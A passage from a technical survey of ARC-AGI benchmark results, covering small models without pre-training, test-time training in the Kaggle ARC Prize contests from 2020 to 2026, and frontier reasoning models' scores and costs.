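| HRM | Those 400 and 560 others | 41% |
| mvakde's transformer | All the puzzles together, from several ARC-style collections | 44% |
| TRM | The 400 evaluation puzzles and 560 others | 44.6% |

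ARC Prize concluded that HRM gained little from learning across puzzles, because leaving out 560 of them lowered its score by only 10 points. But training on one of the 400 evaluation puzzles could still have helped HRM solve the others. ARC Prize hadn't had time to train HRM on each puzzle separately, and it guessed that doing so would lower the score to about the level of CompressARC. When mvakde ran this test on a different model, the score did fall to about that level. More than half of that model's score depended on training on other puzzles, even though there were only about a thousand.

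Some designs need this practice more than others. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) compares TRM with VARC, an image-based network of 18 million weights. Both could train on each new puzzle before answering it. Without earlier training on other ARC puzzles, TRM did very badly, while VARC remained competitive.

Training on the puzzle itself still makes a big difference. The small transformer in *arc tiny transformer models*, which has 50 million weights, solved 9% of the public evaluation puzzles with a single answer to each. It solved 47.75% after further training on the puzzles' examples, with 128 candidate answers from altered copies of each puzzle and two attempts allowed. The candidates and the extra attempt must account for some of that gain. Pooling the candidates from three separately trained copies of the model raised the score to 51.5%.

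Different training runs also solve different puzzles. Several of mvakde's runs together solved 55% of the puzzles, compared with 44% for the reported model. To benefit from this, the system would need a way to identify the right answers.

### Search with no neural network

AlexNot uses neither pre-training nor neural networks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes it as an evolutionary search for the simplest programs that fit a puzzle's examples. Like CompressARC, it looks for a short description of the puzzle, but its descriptions are programs that people can read. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the same Core Knowledge that ARC assumes, guide the search towards promising ideas.

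AlexNot scored 13.33% (16 of 120 puzzles) on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set. It uses about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this score with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, where third place scored 12.64% on the private set. The two sets are similar in difficulty, but anyone writing pattern-matchers can look through the public puzzles for ideas, while entrants could not study the private ones as they designed their systems.

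Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, which builds on a pre-trained model. The combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of the 2026 contest, which they take as evidence that the two approaches work better together. But *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model scored 33.06% on the semi-private set without AlexNot, within the contest's limits. The set-ups may differ, so the combined score alone is weak evidence of how much AlexNot added.

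Sixteen solved puzzles are hard to explain as luck, since a random grid is almost never right. A search can solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without any trained model if a person supplies useful pieces to search through.

### Human knowledge in the design

Developers who know a lot about ARC puzzles build some of that knowledge into each of these systems, so none of them starts from nothing. A critic could say that the developers' knowledge just takes the place of pre-training.

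CompressARC is open to this objection. Rotating or flipping a puzzle, swapping its colours or reordering its examples doesn't change how the network treats it. The network also has operations for shifting a grid by one cell and for carrying a value along a row or column. Liao and Gu call the architecture "heavily engineered" and say they used the public training puzzles to improve it, although the network never trains on them. The design also shows in CompressARC's mistakes. In one puzzle that requires extending a pattern to the centre of the grid, it continues the pattern correctly for a short distance and then guesses, because its operations handle short ranges better than long ones.

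Altered copies also add knowledge, because the developer knows that a rotated puzzle still has a consistent rule, a fact the network would otherwise have to discover. mvakde uses them but regards this as a kind of cheating and would like to find a way to do without them.

Small choices about how to represent a puzzle can greatly affect a system's score. mvakde's transformer uses three-dimensional position codes, which encode how the cells are arranged. With ordinary one-dimensional codes, which treat the puzzle as one long line of cells, its score fell from 44% to 24%. Removing the numbers that identify each task also lowered the score to 24%.

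A design that suits one type of puzzle may also fail on another. When Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced TRM's attention mechanism with a simpler component, the score on hard Sudoku puzzles rose from 74.7% to 87.4%. However, the score fell from 44.6% to 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 85.3% to zero on mazes.

The scores are still meaningful, although the objection is right about where the knowledge comes from. ARC is designed for solvers that already have Core Knowledge, as people do. Knowing that a mirrored shape is still the same shape doesn't reveal the rule of any particular puzzle, which CompressARC still has to find from a few examples. HRM's 32% on the semi-private set shows that this can work on puzzles that the developers never saw. Scores that exist only for the public sets, including those of mvakde's transformer, don't show this.

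These systems show that a designer can supply some of the necessary background knowledge by hand instead of through pre-training, at least for a narrow type of puzzle with small grids and ten colours. That knowledge is little use for other tasks, whereas a pre-trained language model can also write code or answer questions in ordinary language.

### How far behind they remain

ARC-AGI-2 gives the clearest comparison with pre-trained models because several results are available for the same set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that the contest's public leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles rather than the public evaluation set, and that the final ranking uses the private ones. The table leaves out TRM and AlexNot because their scores are from the public evaluation set.

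| System, on the ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set | Pre-trained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | No | 2% |
| NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model | Yes | 33.06% |
| Model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | No | 35.69% |
| Reasoning model in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* | Yes | 44.03% |
| Frieder's system | Yes | 87.22% |

The most surprising result here is the 35.69% that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports for a model with about a fiftieth as many parameters as NVARC's. A model without pre-training can therefore do about as well on this test as a much larger pre-trained one. But the article doesn't give the model's developer, method or training data. "Trained from scratch" means only that the model began with random weights. It might have been trained on millions of computer-generated puzzles, in which case the result would be evidence for the value of extensive training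 as much as for learning from a few examples.

The best pre-trained systems are still far ahead. Frieder's system scored more than 50 points higher on the same puzzles, and the winner of the 2026 contest reached 91.25% on the private set. That gap is not due to pre-training alone. Frieder started with a language model of 176 billion parameters, over 2,000 times as many as the small model, and gave it tools to write and test programs. One of his two selected submissions also used weights from further reinforcement learning.

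The agents in Frieder's system have to write working code, inspect what it does and revise it, and a language model learns much of what it needs for this from text and code in pre-training. A network like TRM can refine a grid, but it can't read an error message or explain a rule to another model. Removing pre-training therefore also removes most of the search methods that worked well with language models, and the 50-point gap includes the effect of losing both.

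## Contests on fixed hardware, 2020 to 2026

Frieder's system and the model with 76 million parameters both appeared on the leaderboard of the 2026 ARC Prize contest, held on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The contest gave every entry the same computers and running time. Because no team can buy more hardware for its entry, a jump in the winning score must have another cause, such as better methods, better open models or more training on similar puzzles.

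ARC Prize entries must run without internet access, so they can't call commercial models such as GPT or Claude. In 2025, Chollet and colleagues also began requiring teams to share their solutions before seeing their final scores on the private puzzles.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, by two researchers at VNU University of Science in Hanoi, gives the hardware limits for ARC-AGI-2. A program has four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards, with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and at most 12 hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles. That is the equivalent of 12 minutes per puzzle on one card. The 2025 winner had the same limits, so the last two contests are comparable in this respect. The contests up to 2024 used the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so their scores can't be compared directly with the later ones.

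### From brute force to test-time training

The 2020 winner scored about 20% without a language model. It had a library of hand-written grid operations, such as cropping, mirroring and recolouring, and it tried chains of them until one reproduced the worked examples. On the toy puzzle, two operations would be enough, one to find the most common colour and one to delete everything else. But the number of chains grows exponentially with their length, so 100 operations make 10,000 chains of two and 100 million chains of four. And if a puzzle needs an operation the programmer never thought of, the search will fail however long it runs.

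During the 2024 contest, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The best prize-eligible team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5%. Chollet and colleagues credit the jump to methods that adapt a model to each puzzle at test time, by searching or by changing its weights, and the ARChitects did both.

Their system used test-time training, which Akyürek and colleagues also studied in 2024. Akyürek's version turns the worked examples into practice puzzles by leaving out one at a time. The toy puzzle's three examples give three practice puzzles, each with two examples and a third for the model to predict. The rule "keep the smaller-numbered colour" fails on example 3, so training the model to predict that example makes it less likely to use the rule. Rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids gives many more practice puzzles.

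Changing all of a model's weights for every puzzle would take too much memory and time. Systems like these usually train a low-rank adapter instead. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and the model uses

W + s × BA

where s is a fixed scaling factor and only the two thin matrices B and A change. If W has d rows and d columns, and the adapter has rank r, training changes 2dr numbers instead of d². For d = 2,560 and r = 256, this is about 1.3 million numbers instead of 6.6 million. The system discards the adapter after each puzzle and starts again with a fresh one.

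### One puzzle in the 2025 winner's system

NVARC, which won in 2025, follows the ARChitects' design. It uses a language model with at most 4 billion parameters that writes the output grid directly, without a chain of thought. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes what the released version does with each puzzle:

1. It makes 128 altered copies of the worked examples, using eight rotations and reflections and 16 recolourings, and trains a fresh adapter on them once.
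2. It shows the model 16 altered views of the test input.
3. For each view, it builds the answer one token at a time and keeps every partial grid to which the model gives a probability above 0.2.
4. It converts the finished grids back to their original orientation and colours, then measures how likely the model finds each one in eight new views.
5. It ranks the grids by how often the search found them and how likely they looked in the new views, and submits the top two.

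The search in step 3 is more reliable than random sampling. If an answer has a probability of 0.2, ten random samples will miss it 11% of the time, while this search always finds every answer above the cut-off. It can't return more than five grids per view, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But for a grid of 100 cells to pass the cut-off, the model must give its cells an average probability of about 98.4%, which helps explain why the system needs to train on the puzzle before it searches.

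Scoring from several views, which the ARChitects also used, helps to reject wrong rules that fit only by accident. Suppose the model gives the "keep the first colour" grid a probability of 0.6 in four views but only 0.01 in the other four, where mirroring has made the rule contradict an example. Suppose it gives the correct grid 0.3 in all eight. The wrong grid has the slightly higher average probability, 0.305 against 0.3. The system instead averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities, where lower is better:

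wrong grid: (4 × 0.51 + 4 × 4.61) / 8 = 2.56

correct grid: 1.20

The correct grid wins easily, because this average heavily penalises an answer that looks very unlikely from some angles.

In the Hanoi team's runs on the hidden semi-private set, the released NVARC model averaged 28.96%. Without test-time training or the search, it scored 10.42%, even though a larger model helped to choose among its answers. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth gave 25.69%. Training for two passes over 160 examples gave 20.00%, though that run also changed the search cut-off. These were single runs, and repeated runs of the same system typically differed by about 2 points, but the drop to 10.42% is far too big to be noise. Because that run removed both test-time training and the search, it can't separate their effects.

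### Moving the reasoning offline

The other main part of NVARC's method was training on mostly synthetic puzzles. According to NVIDIA, whose team built NVARC, long chains of thought, tool use and agents couldn't fit within Kaggle's time limit. The team therefore did the complex reasoning beforehand, in a system that generated new puzzles, and trained a small model on the results. The training data consisted of 3.26 million altered samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic.

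Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC won with a score of 24.03% on the private set and cost about $0.20 per task. That comes to about $48 for all 240 hidden puzzles.

The cost excludes work done before the contest. The limits apply only once a program starts running, so a team can spend as much as it likes beforehand on generating puzzles and training a model. The contest therefore controls well for hardware at test time, but not for practice or pre-training.

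More practice on synthetic puzzles doesn't always help, though. The Hanoi team trained NVARC's model on several new collections, including one with 95,993 puzzles built from 12,000 rules. None of the resulting models beat the 31.72% average of a model trained further on real ARC puzzles alone. In one experiment, training on 36,000 synthetic puzzles raised accuracy from 5.8% to 61.7% on new puzzles from the same generator, but the score on a sample of real ARC puzzles fell from 9 to 8 correct answers out of 47.

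The synthetic puzzles differed from real ones in many ways. For example, their outputs were usually much smaller than their inputs, and every input had a strip of colours that worked as a key. These results are evidence against the idea that practice on any large set of ARC-like puzzles will raise a score, but practice on puzzles that resemble the test more closely could still help.

### Four teams above 85%

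Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Faisal reports that three more teams passed 85%, the target ARC Prize had set for a bonus prize. Tufa Labs came second.

Luck can't explain a rise from 24% to 91%. With 120 private puzzles, the standard error on a score of 91% is only about 2.6 points. Four teams scored above 85%, so the rise wasn't due to one lucky entry, although the contest had grown and a larger field makes an unusually good top score more likely. The ARC-AGI-2 contest and a parallel one on interactive games had 8,466 teams between them.

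Frieder's paper describes a system that scores 87.22% on the semi-private puzzles with four L4 cards. The system runs several coding agents on each puzzle, using the open reasoning model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Each agent is a copy of the model that can write files, run programs and act on the results. The agents work separately, building and testing programs that turn the example inputs into their outputs. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids.

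NVIDIA's team had ruled out this kind of heavy reasoning a year earlier. The model has 176 billion parameters, 51 billion of which belong to a lookup table that can stay in the computer's ordinary memory. The other 125 billion would take up about 250 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but the four cards have 96 gigabytes in total.

Frieder made the model fit mainly by shrinking its experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights are in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Frieder removed some experts, stored the rest at about three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. A small helper model, trained on records of the agents' work, speeds up text generation by drafting tokens ahead of the main model.

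### More thinking from the same four cards

The Hanoi team used the same open model and reported its attempts one by one, including the failures. Their paper is the best record of why so much changed on the same hardware.

They began with a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, which can generate about 490 tokens per second on the four cards. That allows 21 million tokens in 12 hours, or about 62,000 for each of roughly 340 test grids. An attempt often needs more. In one test with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt, about half the attempts reached the limit, and only 8% of those gave the right grid. Attempts that finished before the limit were right between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on their length.

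In the contest, raising the limit on each of two attempts from 64,000 to 88,000 tokens lowered the score from 26.81% to 18.89%, because time ran out before the system reached many of the puzzles. Without a deadline, one attempt of up to 88,000 tokens and another of up to 64,000 gave a score of 53.33% on the public puzzles.

The team eventually reached 44.03% with Qwen3.8-27B. The system gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any puzzle a second attempt with a shorter limit. After each answer, the model wrote its rule as a Python program, which the system checked against the examples. Asking for the program in a separate request had lowered the score to 21.39%, since the model had to reread its long reasoning. Asking for both in one request avoided this and seems to have added a few points.

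Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses only 6 billion parameters for each token, so in principle it needs less than a quarter of the computation of the 27-billion-parameter model. But at first it was about three times slower, because its weights filled most of the cards' memory. That left little room for the cache, which holds the text of every attempt in progress, so the cards could work on only a few attempts at once.

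The team removed experts to free up memory. The table shows how its scores on the semi-private set changed.

| Set-up of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Cache, in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 experts per layer | 0.5 million | 25.00% |
| 384 experts | 1.4 million | 32.64% |
| 288 experts, with a time-out fault fixed | 1.8 million | 44.17% |
| 296 experts, with better prompts and use of programs | 2.0 million | 53.33% |
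| The same, with a tool for testing programs | 2.0 million | 54.44% to 56.67% |

Most rows in the table combine more than one change, so it doesn't show exactly how much any one step helped. The time-out fault, for instance, had restarted every attempt that took over two hours. In a simulation of the contest with all 512 experts, the system left about 160 of 343 test grids unanswered, which suggests why memory mattered so much. Separate tests found no loss of accuracy from removing a quarter of the experts.

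Removing more experts did damage the model, sometimes in unexpected ways. The version with 288 experts still reasoned well about grids, but more than a third of its Python programs wouldn't run, mostly because of bad indentation. In a controlled test, restoring eight experts per layer, chosen mainly because the model used them when writing code, cut the share of broken programs from 37.6% to 5.5%.

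The contest fixes hardware and time, but this does not fully fix test-time compute. With better software and a smaller model in memory, the same four cards can produce far more useful reasoning in 12 hours. Some of the rise in scores since 2025 therefore comes from more test-time compute, though nobody had to pay for more hardware.

### Better models, better agents or more practice

The Hanoi team's first serious runs with three different models gave almost the same score.

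| Model | First serious run | Final system |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's grid model | 28.96% | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.81% | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25.00% | 56.67% |

The figures for NVARC's model are averages of several runs, and the others are single runs. Swapping in a newer model gained nothing by itself. The newer models scored higher only after the team worked out how to run them within the limits, and similar effort on NVARC's model gained just 4 points. The improvement therefore depended on both a better model, which raised the highest score the system could reach, and better engineering, which brought the system closer to that score.

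An older attempt to write programs for ARC-AGI-2 also suggests that the model matters. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes how two developers spent about three months extending SOAR, the self-improving system of Pourcel and colleagues, to the harder puzzles. They scored 1.67% on the semi-private set. Frieder's agents also write programs and check them on the examples, so program synthesis itself can't explain the difference. But the two efforts differ in more than the model, because Frieder's agents could also test and revise their work at length.

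Agent design and further training probably explain much of the gap between Frieder and the Hanoi team. Both used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on four L4 cards for 12 hours, but Frieder scored 87.22% and the Hanoi team 56.67%. The Hanoi team's agent could test a program at most twice per attempt. Frieder used several independent agents, a refiner and, in one selected entry, further reinforcement learning. Because all these differences were present at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the 30-point gap.

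The effect of practice is the hardest to isolate. The Hanoi team trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own correct chains of thought, nearly all for public ARC puzzles. At the same token limit, it then solved 63 of 172 public test grids in one attempt, up from 57, a difference that could easily be chance. A later version, trained on a larger set, about a quarter of which came from other models, scored 29.03% in the contest, 15 points below the earlier version with the same code. When trained instead to give answers without reasoning, on 37,201 examples, the model scored 2.08%.

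So extra training on these puzzles did little for a model that could already reason about them. Such training could still be a cause of the gains, because Qwen's developers may have included many ARC-like puzzles in the original training, and a few more would then add little. Reinforcement learning on the agents' own work, as in Frieder's system, also differs from training on finished solutions.

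### Were the frontier gains bought with compute?

In their March 2026 survey, Vahdati and colleagues took the low contest scores as a sign that frontier models owed their gains to compute. The argument was reasonable at the time. NVARC had scored 24% at $0.20 per task, while Poetiq's loop around Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54% at about $31 per task. If the new methods had improved reasoning itself, some of that improvement should have appeared in the contest entries, which ran on four modest graphics cards.

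The 2024 results already fitted this argument poorly. ARC Prize also ran a public leaderboard that allowed frontier models and about 1,000 times as much compute as the contest, and was surprised that the scores stayed close to the contest's. Berman's system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 53.6% on the leaderboard. The ARChitects scored 53.5% in the contest with a small model that trained on each puzzle, a better method that made up for having far less compute. The two scores come from different hidden sets.

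The 2026 contest undercuts the argument much more directly, because high scores on ARC-AGI-2 evidently don't require heavy spending on each puzzle. Within nine months of the survey, four teams had scored above 85% under the same limits as NVARC, which had scored 24%. If a full run still costs about what it did in 2025, Chen's system beat Poetiq's score by 37 points at less than a hundredth of the cost per puzzle.

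A weaker form of the argument is still plausible, in which compute produced the gains but most of it was used before the contest began. The open models that made these scores possible came from large training runs, which no contest limits, and their developers may have used frontier models' output to build them.

The contest systems still depend on test-time compute. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* cites ARC Prize's own tests of Qwen3.8-27B, which used the semi-private set and had no 12-hour limit. The model scored 1.5% with thinking turned off, 22.8% at low reasoning effort and 42.4% at the highest setting, which cost $0.45 per task. The weights were the same each time, so nearly all of the 42.4% score depended on extended thinking.

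## Frontier models on the static puzzles

Outside the contest, ARC Prize tests commercial models as well as open ones like Qwen3.8-27B, and usually records the cost along with the score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also covers the two grid-puzzle versions, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The developers of the leading models reveal little about how these models work, so the tests show when scores rose much more clearly than why.

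### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 18% on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5% for GPT-4o. It beat the best non-reasoning model by only 4 points and was much slower, taking 70 hours on the 400 public puzzles, while GPT-4o and Claude took 30 minutes.

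ARC Prize described o1 as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. It expected the model to do well on problems that resembled chains of thought from its training, and to struggle with problems that needed a new kind of reasoning. It also pointed out that the accuracy of a brute-force search, like that of o1, rises steadily with each doubling of compute. Brute-force search can solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1 without any AI, but ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

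The full version of o1 had three levels of reasoning effort. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compares them all on the semi-private set.

| Model | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 11,000 | $0.11 | 14% |
| R1 | 6,000 | $0.06 | 15.8% |
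| o1, low effort | 7,000 | $0.43 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium effort | 13,000 | $0.79 | 31% |
| o1, high effort | 22,000 | $1.31 | 35% |

R1-Zero is the most informative of these models because DeepSeek trained it to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek also trained R1 to imitate example chains of thought, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The two models' ARC scores differ by less than two percentage points, so the examples seem to have made R1's reasoning shorter without making it much better at the puzzles. R1-Zero also did well on mathematics, scoring 71% on AIME 2024 to R1's 76%. ARC Prize concluded that models don't need human examples to reason accurately in subjects where a program can check the answers, though it thought the examples still helped models reason about a wider range of subjects.

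### o3 in December 2024

OpenAI's next model, o3, scored far higher than these. ARC Prize tested a preview of it at two levels of compute that OpenAI had chosen. The model made six attempts, or samples, at each puzzle in the smaller run and 1,024 in the larger one, which ARC Prize estimated used roughly 172 times as much compute.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score, semi-private set | 75.7% | 87.5% |
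| Score, public evaluation set | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

The larger run used its extra compute to generate far more samples, not longer ones. Dividing tokens by samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs on the semi-private set. On the public set, the larger run's samples were only about half as long as the smaller run's. Many of the samples probably ran in parallel, since the larger run used 170 times the tokens but took only about 11 times as long.

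The 12-point gain on the semi-private set is therefore a fairly clean measure of what more sampling added. It comes to about 1.6 points per doubling of the number of samples, half of what Greenblatt got with GPT-4o, although o3 started from a much higher score and had less room to improve. Even with 1,024 samples, o3 failed to solve about 9% of the public set, including puzzles that ARC Prize considered straightforward for people.

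The first 75.7% is much harder to explain because several factors could have contributed. A single o3 sample was about two and a half times as long as o1's average at high effort, OpenAI had trained o3 differently, and six samples give some advantage over one. OpenAI also said it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

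Practising on those puzzles broke no rule, since the public training set exists for that purpose and contest teams use it too. But *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* recalls that, in Chollet's view of intelligence, a solver shouldn't need much training on the domain or on each task, and might also be expected to use little computation. The o3 preview did poorly on both counts. Still, training on 300 ARC puzzles can't explain its improvement on other benchmarks. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reports that o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 25%.

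### Three prices for the same tokens

Published estimates of o3's cost per puzzle differ by a factor of ten, even though the number of tokens never changed. OpenAI had not set a price for the preview, so ARC Prize used the prices of other models and revised its estimates twice.

| Estimate | Implied price per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
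| Spring 2025, using the price of o1-pro | about $600 | $200 | $20,000 |
| December 2025, using the price of o3-pro | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The $20,000 figure comes from Chollet and colleagues and looks rough, because 57 million tokens at $600 per million would cost about $34,000. Whether the smaller run met ARC Prize's $10,000 limit also depends on the price used. A hundred puzzles at $200 each would have cost twice the limit, while the latest estimate for the whole run is $2,680. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

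Dollar figures are useful for deciding whether to use a model, but they are an unreliable measure of computation because a developer can change its prices without changing the model.

### What o3 was doing

Chollet conjectured that o3 searched through chains of thought, using a second model to rate how promising each one looked. He compared this to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which explores a tree of possible moves and uses a neural network to guide the search. He described each chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language. He attributed the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle to the search having to explore a huge number of these programs and back out of dead ends.

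He also saw two weaknesses in such a system. Its programs are written in English, so another model has to judge them, and that model may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. He believed that o3 also depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled.

Researchers at OpenAI gave a simpler account. They described o1 and o3 as language models trained with reinforcement learning, and said o3 had much more of that training. On this account, o3 writes one long chain of thought, and any searching or backtracking happens inside it because the model learned to do this in training.

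The token counts fit OpenAI's account better than the conjecture might suggest. A thousand separate chains of 56,000 tokens would use the 57 million tokens without searching a tree of possibilities. ARC Prize later wrote, in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, that OpenAI had told it to set the number of samples separately from the reasoning effort. R1-Zero also showed that reinforcement learning can produce useful chains of thought without human examples, at least well enough to score 14% on ARC-AGI-1.

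None of this rules out a guided search inside each sample. OpenAI didn't say how the 1,024 answers were reduced to the one or two that o3 submitted. The method could have been a majority vote or a model that judged the answers.

The disagreement affects how much of the gain counts as search. If a separate evaluator guided o3, software around the model may have produced much of the improvement. If o3 wrote each chain unaided, most of the improvement over o1 came from training, and sampling added the last 12 points plus whatever o3 gained from using six samples instead of one.

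### The o3 that customers got

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested the previous December. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model could also read images, was tuned for chat and other products, and used less computation per question. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, although its training data probably included some of the public puzzles.

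This o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort it often failed to return an answer, so at first ARC Prize had only partial results. It answered 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. By June 2025, ARC Prize had a full result of 60.8%, at $0.50 per puzzle.

The partial result shows how easily missing answers can distort a score. The 82% was much too high because the easier puzzles came back first. Counting the 63 missing answers as wrong, as ARC Prize usually does, would have given about 30%, which was much too low.

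The released o3 also gives a rough idea of how much of the December result depended on direct training on ARC and repeated sampling. Compared with o1 at high effort, the preview with six samples scored about 41 points higher, and the released o3 at high effort scored about 26 points higher. So nearly two thirds of the gain remained in a model that had no direct training on ARC and used far less computation. This is only suggestive, because the two versions of o3 also differed in other ways.

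OpenAI's o3-pro, a more expensive version of the released o3, did no better. It scored 59.3% at $4.16 per puzzle, about eight times the cost of o3 at high effort. The 1.5-point difference between their scores could easily be chance.

### From zero to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, ordinary language models scored 0% and public reasoning models scored in the single digits, according to ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt (quoted in Willison, 2025). Chollet had expected the new puzzles to reduce o3's score to under 30%, even with heavy compute. The released o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort.

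The table shows the scores from that point on. The GPT-5 and Grok 4 scores are from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the GPT-5.2 score is OpenAI's own figure, cited by IntuitionLabs. The others are from ARC Prize, whose current results page lists scores without costs.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
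| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Mid-2025 | GPT-5, high effort | 9.9% | $0.73 |
| Mid-2025 | Grok 4 | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |

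The biggest jumps came between model versions. GPT-5.1 scored 17.6%, and GPT-5.2 tripled that. By comparison, Poetiq's refinement loop added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score at 38 times the cost.

Differences near the top mean very little. The semi-private set has 120 puzzles, and the scores of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 differ by one puzzle. ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes the best models. On ARC Prize's results page, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are tied for the highest score, 98.5%. They may all be failing the same one or two puzzles.

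Reaching these scores also became much cheaper. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the same as the o3 preview had scored with 1,024 samples. Qwen cost $0.45 per puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2. If it cost no more than that on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize's latest estimate of o3's cost is right, the same score became about 10,000 times cheaper in 20 months.

### More effort or a better model

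A score can rise because the same model uses more test-time compute, or because a new model does better at every level of effort. ARC Prize tested o1 and the released o3 on ARC-AGI-1 at three levels of effort, so its results can separate the two effects.

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Gain from more effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 20.5% | 31% | 35% | 14.5 points |
| o3, as released | 41% | 53% | 60.8% | 19.8 points |
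| Gain from the newer model | 20.5 points | 22 points | 25.8 points | |

The total gain from o1 at low effort to o3 at high effort is 40.3 points. If effort is raised before the model is changed, 14.5 points are due to effort and 25.8 to the new model. In the reverse order, the split is 19.8 and 20.5. Both splits are correct. They differ because o3 gained more from extra thinking than o1 did, so about 5 points of the total required both changes. o3 at low effort still scored higher than o1 at high effort.

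One problem with this comparison is that "low" doesn't mean the same amount of computation for both models. OpenAI decides what each one does, and o3 might use more computation than o1 at all three settings.

Comparing models at the same cost avoids that problem, but a newer model with a lower price per token can do more thinking for the same money. In June 2025, a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.8% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle. Later that year, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at the same cost. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 show a similar jump, from 8.6% at $1.93 to 37.6% at $2.20. But ARC Prize ran Opus 4 with a thinking limit of 16,000 tokens and Opus 4.5 with a limit of 64,000. Opus 4.5 may have used many more tokens at a lower price per token, in which case some of the apparent improvement in the model comes from the extra thinking.

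By 2026, the best models needed little effort to score well. LLM Reference, which copies data from ARC Prize's leaderboard, lists ARC-AGI-2 scores at several settings for a model released on 9 November 2026. The date and top score match Claude Fable 5.2.

| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
| Low | 86.7% |
| Medium | 89.6% |
| High | 90.4% |
| Maximum | 92.5% |
| Best published result | 93.8% |

Scores differ by about 7 points across the effort settings, while the lowest setting scores more than 30 points above the best single models of December 2025. Most of the gain since then therefore came from a newer generation of models. The 7 points still matter, because the best result has fewer than half as many failures as the lowest setting. When a model already solves 87% of the puzzles, extra effort can't add many points, however useful it is.

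A setting below the maximum gave the best result, but only by about one or two puzzles. Claude Opus 5's results are similarly noisy. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-2, and 97.5% at both settings on ARC-AGI-1. On the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, maximum effort solved several that high effort missed, but missed a couple that high effort solved.

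### When longer reasoning adds nothing

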